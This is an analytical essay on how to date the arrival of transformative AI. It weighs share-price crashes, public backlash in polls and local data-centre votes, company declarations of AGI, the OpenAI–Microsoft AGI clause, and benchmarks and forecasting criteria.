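Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You use a simpler rule in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), named after Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can recognise a bubble in advance. They searched American industries since the 1920s for run-ups, in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To leave out recoveries from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% beginning within two years of the run-up.

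Of the 40 run-ups in the study, 21 ended in a crash, so a doubling is little better than a coin toss as a warning. In the cases that did crash, prices peaked about six months after the run-up first met the definition, having risen by about another 30% on average. Crashes were more common after larger run-ups, following about 80% of those in which an industry beat the market by 150 percentage points.

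Chip shares are the obvious candidates for a share-price frenzy in 2026. According to Mint, they doubled and then fell by 43%, with most of the rise coming between a low in March and the high in June.

| Condition | Chip shares in 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 100% in two years | Met, unless the March low was below the level of June 2024 |
| At least 100 points more than the market over the same two years | Uncertain |
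| At least 50% in five years | Met, unless the March low was more than a quarter below the level of June 2021 |
| A later fall of at least 40% | Met, between August and November |

The condition about beating the market is the hardest to meet. If the whole market had returned 40% in those two years, chip shares would have needed to return 140%. Doubling would have beaten the market by only 60 percentage points.

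This application differs from the study in other ways too. Greenwood and his co-authors compare the price with its level exactly two years earlier, whereas the newspaper figure runs from a low to a high, which makes any rise look as large as possible. They measure returns, including dividends, for every listed American company in an industry, weighted by size. The chip index covers only 30 large companies, some of them foreign. The study's method also requires the date when the run-up first met the definition, which a report of the peak doesn't give. One can conclude at most that chip shares have had a crash by this definition and probably a run-up, at least in absolute terms.

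A wider basket of shares might never meet the threshold of a 100% gain in two years. If the seven companies in Furman's comparison had exactly tripled in value over four years at an even pace, they would have gained 73% every two years. To gain 100% every two years, they would have needed to quadruple. They more than tripled, and probably not at an even pace, so they may have met the threshold in some months. Two bettors who both meant "AI shares" could easily get different answers, depending on which companies they counted.

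The rule also needs a minimum time that a price must stay past its threshold. At 48% below its record, Nvidia was well past a 40% crash threshold, but a one-day rise of 31.5% would have brought it back to about 32% below (0.52 × 1.315 = 0.68). Chip shares were erratic even before the autumn. On nearly half of July's trading days, the index closed at least 4% higher or lower than the day before. Using monthly averages would avoid most of these crossings but would add a few weeks' delay.

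### Whether a crash means that the technology failed

The economic historian Carlota Perez gives reasons to expect a crash on the way to a technology's success, though crashes are often taken as proof that the technology was overrated. Her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the last 250 years into five technological revolutions: mechanised cotton; steam and railways; steel and electricity; cars and mass production; and computers. Each went through roughly the same sequence of stages as it spread through the economy.

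At first a few entrepreneurs develop the technology while most of the economy carries on as before. Early profits then attract investors, who put in more money than the new industries can use well. Perez calls this phase the frenzy. Share prices stop reflecting what companies earn, and investors pay for far more canals, railways or cables than customers yet need. The frenzy ends in a crash. Governments and businesses then adapt their rules and habits during a turning point, which may last a few years or more than a decade. The technology spreads through the whole economy only after that, partly because the infrastructure built during the frenzy is still there and now cheap to use.

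After Britain's railway mania peaked, railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network more than doubled in length as companies finished lines they had planned in the boom. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 78%, but the percentage of American adults who used the internet rose every year. Shares in Cisco, whose equipment directs internet traffic, did not regain their March 2000 price until December 2025, according to Mint.

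A weakness of Perez's examples is that she started from technologies known to have succeeded. Frenzy and crash can accompany a technology of almost any importance. Shares in British bicycle makers more than tripled in early 1896 and had lost most of their value by the end of 1898. The bicycle was useful, and millions of people bought one, but it didn't transform the economy.

A crash is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is transformative. Suppose 80% of frenzies over transformative technologies end in a crash, and 90% of those over disappointing ones. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of being transformative before a crash should lower that estimate only to 47% afterwards (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9)). These percentages are invented, but the estimate will change little as long as crashes are about equally common in both groups.

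Perez's phases are also hard to use as markers. She gives no threshold for when a frenzy begins, and turning points vary too much in length to predict from her account how long after a crash the wider effects should appear. AI may not even have a frenzy of its own in her scheme. In 2024 she argued that AI belongs to the computer revolution that began in 1971. On that view, its frenzy was the dot-com boom, and the 2026 market fall happened well after the turning point had begun.

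Evidence that AI had failed would have to come from its use. Customers would cancel subscriptions, data centres would stand empty, and most leading companies' revenue from outside the AI industry would shrink for several quarters. OpenAI's reported trouble increasing its sales is a small sign in that direction, but it concerns one company over about two months. If combined revenue kept growing through 2027 while share prices stayed low, the crash would have shown only that investors had paid too much.

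## Public backlash as a marker

Share prices depend on what investors expect of AI. The rest of the public gives its view in polls, votes and protests, and commentators call it a backlash when that view turns hostile. They use the word for four different things:

- unfavourable opinion, or what people say about AI when a pollster asks;
- AI's rank among voters' concerns, or whether they care enough to raise it themselves;
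- action, from protests and ballot measures to strikes and violence;
- government responses, such as hearings, new laws and refused permits.

Only opinion of AI and its rank among public concerns can be measured repeatedly with the same question. Anyone can count protests and ballot measures, but the total depends on what counts as one and how often people can vote. Government responses depend heavily on who holds office.

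### Opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of every survey so far.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
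| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The 2021 survey used slightly different wording, so the safest comparisons start in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Concern rose by 14 percentage points over the next eight months and has changed little since. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so the later changes may be sampling error.

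A bettor who had defined backlash as more than half of Americans being more concerned than excited about AI would have dated it to the summer of 2023, when AI had barely begun to affect work. The share was exactly 50% in 2025, just short of the threshold, and above it again in 2026, although opinion had probably not changed.

The flat line since 2023 could hide a change in how strongly people feel, because someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times. The national figure also hides differences by age, since concern among young adults has kept rising, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

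Answers to questions about jobs have changed more. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. People can make that prediction without having seen any effect. Workers know more about their own jobs, and far fewer of them are worried. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that 27% of workers in September 2026 feared that technology could make their job obsolete. That was a sizeable rise of seven points in a year, although Gallup asked about technology in general.

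Many other polls give a striking figure but no trend. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults held that view before the November 2026 elections, while 27% thought the pace was about right. Without earlier answers to the same question, this result can't show when opinion changed.

Switching between pollsters is also risky. In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). An Ohio Northern University poll that month found that 55% opposed building them in their own communities (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*). The first poll would have crossed a 60% threshold, but not the second.

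### AI's rank among voters' concerns

People can dislike AI without considering it an urgent problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, and they may name more than one. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" stood at 1% in September 2026 and had not exceeded 1% since at least March. Government and poor leadership came first in September, at 30%, followed by the cost of living at 13%.

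In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll weeks later, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

The 3% and 56% results can both be right. A voter can call five issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. Asking about data centres by name also reminds people of them. The outcome of a bet on whether AI had become "a top issue" in 2026 could therefore have depended on which poll question was used to settle it.

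### The vote of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a count by the news channel CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In 40 of them, voters backed restrictions or rejected proposals that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*.

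*Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, held the first US referendum against data centres in April 2026, and that voters approved the restrictions by about two to one. Opponents held a nationwide protest in July. Dating the backlash by votes and protests would therefore place it in 2026, three years later than dating it by Pew's question.

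Even this one-sided result is hard to quantify precisely. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) lists four measures in Maine, using a count by the election website Ballotpedia. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) names eight Maine towns with measures and cites a national total of 44. Anyone betting on "at least 43 measures" would have needed to specify whose count would settle the bet.

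The 41 places were also not a random sample of the country. Most of the states require petitions or other signs of public support before a measure can reach the ballot, so places with strong opposition were more likely to vote. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. But opposition isn't confined to these places. In NBC's national exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community.

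Not all the measures were bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only to facilities above a certain power demand, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. Someone who votes for a six-month pause may only want better terms from the developer.

AI seems to have decided few of the other races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't determine people's votes outside certain local contests and the ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but voters also had the Iran war, the economy and President Trump to consider.

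Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters". This is weak evidence that voters punished support for AI unless we also know the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

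Reason, which considers it a data-centre election after all, acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. That is plausible, since several Republicans did change position, but it makes the issue's effect on the result almost impossible to measure.

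### What voters objected to

Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use, air pollution and noise, which come from building and running data centres rather than from what AI can do. A data centre running useless models would use as much power as one running capable models on the same hardware, and the neighbours' bills would be the same.

Even the link between AI and electricity bills is uncertain. Household electricity prices have risen by more than 10% nationally since 2024 and by more than 20% in Ohio, according to Tom's Guide, but fuel costs and ageing infrastructure account for some of the increase. The number of ballot measures could therefore rise because natural gas became more expensive.

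The vote may still reflect opinions of AI itself, since data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote against. An exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as their anger about energy prices.

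The exit poll can't show which attitude came first. Worry about AI may turn people against data centres, or a dispute over a local data centre may turn them against AI. A survey could separate the two by asking some people about an AI data centre and others about a factory that uses the same amount of power and water. The difference in opposition would roughly measure how much people object to AI. Even then, they might be objecting to what they expect AI to do.

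### Government responses

Government responses matter most to companies, but they are hard to date. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt permits for large data centres until November 2027, and the governor vetoed it. Anyone betting on the "first statewide moratorium" would have had to specify whether passing the bill was enough. Texas later announced that it would issue no new permits for data centres, but an advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some.

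Laws can also come well before the effects they address, because legislators can act on forecasts as well as on harm that has already happened. Angelo (2026), in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, cites a law firm's count of 26 states that had enacted some AI legislation by February 2026.

The federal response is likely to lag public opinion. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts congressional hearings on AI from early 2027, but says a presidential veto or the 60-vote requirement for most Senate bills could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections. If the threshold for backlash required a federal law, the date it was met would then mostly reflect when the government changed.

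Local restrictions have had little effect on data-centre construction so far. Only three of more than 300 local bans had delayed projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) reports that US data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026. Wider moratoriums could reduce spending on data centres, and that politically caused drop could be mistaken for a loss of confidence in AI.

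### Attacks and expert warnings

In early April 2026, the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman came under attack twice in one week. Authorities charged a 20-year-old man with travelling from Texas, firebombing the house at night and then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he had a manifesto naming AI executives as targets. Two days after the firebombing, someone else drove past the house and shot at it. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

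The attacks received enormous attention, but an attack needs only one person. Its timing may depend on that person's state of mind, a prediction he read or how easily he could find the address. Two months after the attacks, Pew found about the same level of national concern as in 2023. The number of attacks would be more informative if they became frequent and many unconnected people carried them out, but it would still be a poor guide to what most people think.

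Experts may raise the alarm before the economic change they expect has begun. On 13 July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined economists and AI researchers in a statement titled "We Must Act Now", which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. A month later, the lab published the revised payroll study that found no widespread displacement of workers, so the statement came before any such displacement, if it happens at all.

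A statement like this shows roughly when prominent specialists became convinced enough to sign, though the organisers choose the release date. It may be a useful warning. Grace's account of the ozone layer, where concern grew after a scientific academy backed a few researchers, suggests that such statements can also change public opinion. But the onset requires effects that people can see without expertise, and experts may be persuaded by data and models that most people never see.

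### How well backlash tracks AI's effects

The best argument for using backlash as a marker is that it reflects what people notice. Official statistics cover only what someone decided to measure, so they can miss jobs getting worse, a flood of fake images or children no longer doing their own homework. People who experience these changes can tell a pollster immediately.

The public has sometimes noticed a change before experts confirmed it. When a US recession began in December 2007, 31% of Americans named an economic problem in Gallup's survey, and by March 2008, 55% did. The committee of economists that dates American recessions didn't announce this one until December 2008.

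Backlash is also hard for companies to suppress. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the November measures by about 100 to 1, according to an opposition group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and lost nearly everywhere. The group is an interested party, but the result would be impressive even if the spending gap were much smaller.

The main objection to using backlash as a marker is that people can react to warnings about AI as easily as to its effects. Pew's 14-point jump in concern came in the months when ChatGPT made AI front-page news. Three years later the figure was the same, although models had become much stronger and more widely used. If concern had followed AI's effects, it should have risen more slowly at first and kept rising.

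Backlash can also come too late, because workers who never get an interview can't see whether an employer used AI instead of hiring them. Even the payroll study of young workers appeared at least a year after the decline in their employment became notable. The increase in young adults' concern is equally consistent with an effect on their jobs and with publicity about such studies.

Backlash is therefore direct evidence of public awareness but only indirect evidence of the onset of transformative AI. It is most useful for predicting what governments will do.

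### A measurable threshold

Of the series described here, Gallup's question about the most important problem is probably the best basis for a threshold. It comes out monthly, reaches back decades and makes people think of AI for themselves. A possible rule is:

*The backlash has begun when at least 10% of US adults name AI, computers or technology as the most important problem in three consecutive Gallup surveys. Its date is the first of the three.*

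At 10%, AI would have tied with immigration for fourth place in September 2026. Requiring three consecutive surveys removes most flukes. If the true share were 8% and Gallup interviewed 1,000 people at random, about one survey in 20 would show 10% or more after rounding, but three in a row almost never would. The rule should also cover what happens if Gallup skips a month or gives AI its own category. In the second case, the two shares should be added, with anyone who named both counted once.

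Under this rule, the backlash had not begun by September 2026, when the figure was 1%. Two months later, voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. The threshold would not have helped anyone predict whether local opposition would block a building project.

The rule could give a false alarm about AI's effects if electricity bills rose sharply and one person in ten answered "data centres". Gallup might count those answers under technology, and the published percentage wouldn't separate them from answers about lost jobs. A long election campaign or a frightening accident could also keep the figure above 10% for three months.

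The share of people who name AI as a top problem could just as easily stay low when AI is having a real effect. An accountant who loses her job to AI may answer "unemployment" or "the economy", especially if her employer never told her why it cut the job. Other crises can also lower the share. In April 2020, when American unemployment was close to 15%, only 13% of people named an economic problem, presumably because so many named the coronavirus instead. During a war or a pandemic, AI could take over a large share of office work while fewer than 10% of people named it as a problem.

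## Announcements that AGI has been reached

An announcement that AGI exists has an exact date, which opinion polls and employment statistics rarely provide. But it is difficult to decide whose announcement should count. A company can declare that its own system qualifies. Two companies can sign a contract that requires a payment when AGI arrives. Researchers can design a test with a passing score, and a forecasting site can publish criteria and wait for a system to meet them.

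In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he believed AGI had arrived. Four months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had changed their contract so that it no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. Forecasters on Metaculus that year did not expect AGI until about 2030.

### What company leaders have said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The claim defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This definition is looser than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically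 valuable work.

Brockman also left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The launch materials contained no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Both sides of a bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 could therefore have claimed to win.

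Other leaders used different definitions or none, and all of them had something at stake.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Definition used | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI is here | AI that can start, grow and run a billion-dollar company | Sells AI chips |
| Just before Astra's launch | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI is "an irrelevant marketing term" | None | Was about to launch Astra |
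| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Personally believes AGI is here | Generally smarter than humans | Sells Astra |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | None | OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI is two to three years away | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Runs a rival laboratory |

Huang's two claims would date AGI to two different months. He made the March claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, using a definition Fridman had supplied. NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'* reports that Huang imagined an AI agent creating an app that became an instant success and then faded, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By that standard, the billion-dollar company in Fridman's definition wouldn't have to last. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that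 in September Huang gave Nvidia's hardware some of the credit for Astra.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Altman's remark, reported in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, is harder to explain as salesmanship, because claiming AGI might have helped the launch. But calling the term irrelevant also lets a company avoid having to meet anyone's definition of it.

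Hassabis has kept to a demanding definition of AGI but now expects it sooner than he used to. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. He has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, so accuracy may not be the only purpose of his forecasts.

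A company's claim to have reached AGI can be true even if the company benefits from making it, but the timing of the announcement may depend on a product launch or a rival's plans. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company announced for those reasons or because of a change in what its models can do.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft first invested in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies.

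The contract therefore needed a way to recognise AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the charter's definition. But Willison cites a December 2024 report that a 2023 agreement used a financial threshold. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That rule is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures profitability rather than capability. A chatbot well short of AGI might make $100 billion from advertising, while competition could keep the profits from a real AGI below the threshold.

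In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but the panel would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of its revenue, although it could spread payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. It would lose them after 2030 in any case.
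- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

Because of the revenue share, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so they needed an outside judge. The share was 20%, according to The Irish Times, which would have come to about $1.3 billion on OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

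The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which it pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity in return for certainty, and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

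In some ways this was the best of the declaration methods, because it combined a written definition with opposing interests and an independent judge. But the public could not see the full contract, and the two companies could change it by agreement. With billions of dollars at stake, they chose fixed dates over a judgement about AGI. Brockman made his claim when it no longer had contractual consequences, so no panel had to examine it.

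### Scoring a system against human abilities

A test can at least apply the same standard to every company. In October 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

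The scheme covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The researchers divide each ability into narrower ones and test those separately. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2% each. A total score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
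| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In the table, GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from one conversation to the next as a new employee would. This gap explains why people who tried GPT-5 could reach opposite conclusions about it. Hassabis also names memory and continual learning among the main gaps that remain.

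The total hides such gaps. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, but it might be useless in a job that takes months to learn. The score also depends on the choice to weight the ten results equally and add them up. If the score were the lowest of the ten results instead, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

Two scores are a poor basis for projecting when AGI will arrive. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases and would reach 100% early in 2029 at that rate, but it can't pass 90% until somebody solves the memory problem. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5 several times by September 2026, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't indicate how Astra would score.

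The way researchers run a test can affect the score as much as the test's content does. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all the games. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removes that reasoning after each move, as Business Standard explains. The outcome of a bet with a 90% threshold would have depended on which procedure the bet named.

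Removing a model's reasoning may underestimate the model, since people remember what they have just tried. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers had no access to the special software Astra used, which makes its 99.9% hard to compare with their scores. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

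Hassabis has suggested a much harder test, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) calls this the Einstein Test. Passing it would be strong evidence of scientific originality. But most workers would fail it, so a system could do most economically valuable work long before it passed.

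Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, doubts that any test will settle whether AGI has been reached. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, he expects the sign to be whether people leave decisions to AI products. Dating AGI this way would track when systems were deployed more than when they became capable. People may also trust a system before that trust is warranted, or withhold it after it is.

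### The criteria on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers an easier version, and the other covers "general AI". Each requires one system to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
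| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad set of exam questions |
| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot's body |

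In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four easier conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But a single system has to meet all four, and he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun questions to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Newer models could probably pass the two written tests easily. Someone still has to run every test on the same model and publish the results, though, and companies have little commercial reason to spend time on a 1984 video game.

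The Turing test condition is harder to judge now that the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, no longer takes place. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous". The AGI question asks only for a test of the same kind, so it can still be resolved without the competition, but somebody has to judge what would have won.

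| Median forecast | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

According to later Metaculus figures, the forecast date for general AI moved more than two and a half years closer in nine months, while the date for weakly general AI moved by about six weeks. One explanation is that forecasters saw rapid progress on general ability but still had to wait for somebody to try the Atari game. If so, the forecast for the easier question partly measures how long it will take someone to run the test.

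Both questions can also miss the effects most people care about. The question about general AI would stay open even if an AI took over nearly all office work without building a model car. A company's announcement would not resolve it either. Metaculus asked about such announcements separately, and in October 2025 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim AGI before the end of that year.

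### How far the definition moves the date

The widest gap between forecasts for different definitions comes from a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to show that human-level AI is about two decades away or about nine decades away.

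Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it, which would make the gap an estimate of how long adoption takes. But Katja Grace and her co-authors, who ran the survey, told respondents in both questions to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close.

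Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from what people picture when they read the question. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, while "occupation" brings to mind a nurse or a site manager dealing with whatever happens that day. Sarma and colleagues note that changes in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The latest survey also put full automation 48 years earlier than the previous one did, a change far larger than the time between the two surveys.

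The same problem affects more recent forecasts. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026. The panel's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October, without defining it. Lee asks how anyone will grade that prediction, since it had already come true a month before Benaich made it if Brockman's word is enough.

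### The Riemann hypothesis as a milestone

Milestones in mathematics have much clearer criteria. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

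People can agree that the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The release and the certification are one day apart, whereas different definitions of AGI can put its arrival decades apart. Even so, a bet that "AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis" should have specified how much human help it allowed. Alpöge guided the approach, although he said Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

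US unemployment was 4.0% that November, lower than a year earlier. That figure can't show whether a major advance in AI affects jobs, because the monthly household survey covers the week that includes the 12th, which ended before Alpöge released the proof.

Earlier results make a fairer comparison. Astra had already scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, when it came out in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AI that could do some of the hardest work in mathematics was therefore on sale for at least two months while the national employment figures stayed ordinary. Two months is short by the standards of earlier technologies, but it shows that a capability can arrive before its effect on employment.

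Mathematics is also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the economy. Few people make a living by proving theorems, and a computer can check a proof without any information about who will use it. Better mathematical reasoning does not shorten the delays an insurer faces when it wants AI to settle claims.

The proof also wouldn't have raised Claude's mathematics score on the scale of Hendrycks and his co-authors if Claude already had full marks, as GPT-5 did in 2025. Their scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure achievements far above that. A mathematical milestone can therefore show when an AI gained an extraordinary ability, but the AI may still fall short of their definition of AGI because, for example, it can't remember what happened last week.

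### Moving the goalposts

Each time AI passes a famous test, some people say that the test never measured general intelligence. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, but it may also be an honest correction, because nobody knows for certain what a test measures until a machine passes it.

An AI scored at least 85% on the original ARC test, a set of visual puzzles by the researcher François Chollet, sooner than forecasters expected. The median forecast in Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was July 2026, but the question resolved in December 2024. Only four people had made forecasts, so this is weak evidence that people in general were surprised. The test's creators then made harder versions, and people still don't agree that AGI exists, despite Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3.

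When people dismiss a test as too narrow after a system passes it, the system's performance on other tasks can help show whether they are correcting a mistake or making an excuse. If passing the test required general ability, the system should do well at quite different work. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. These results support the view that ARC-AGI-3 measures less than its name suggests. Human scores for comparison would make the evidence stronger, since a good office worker might not get 100% either.

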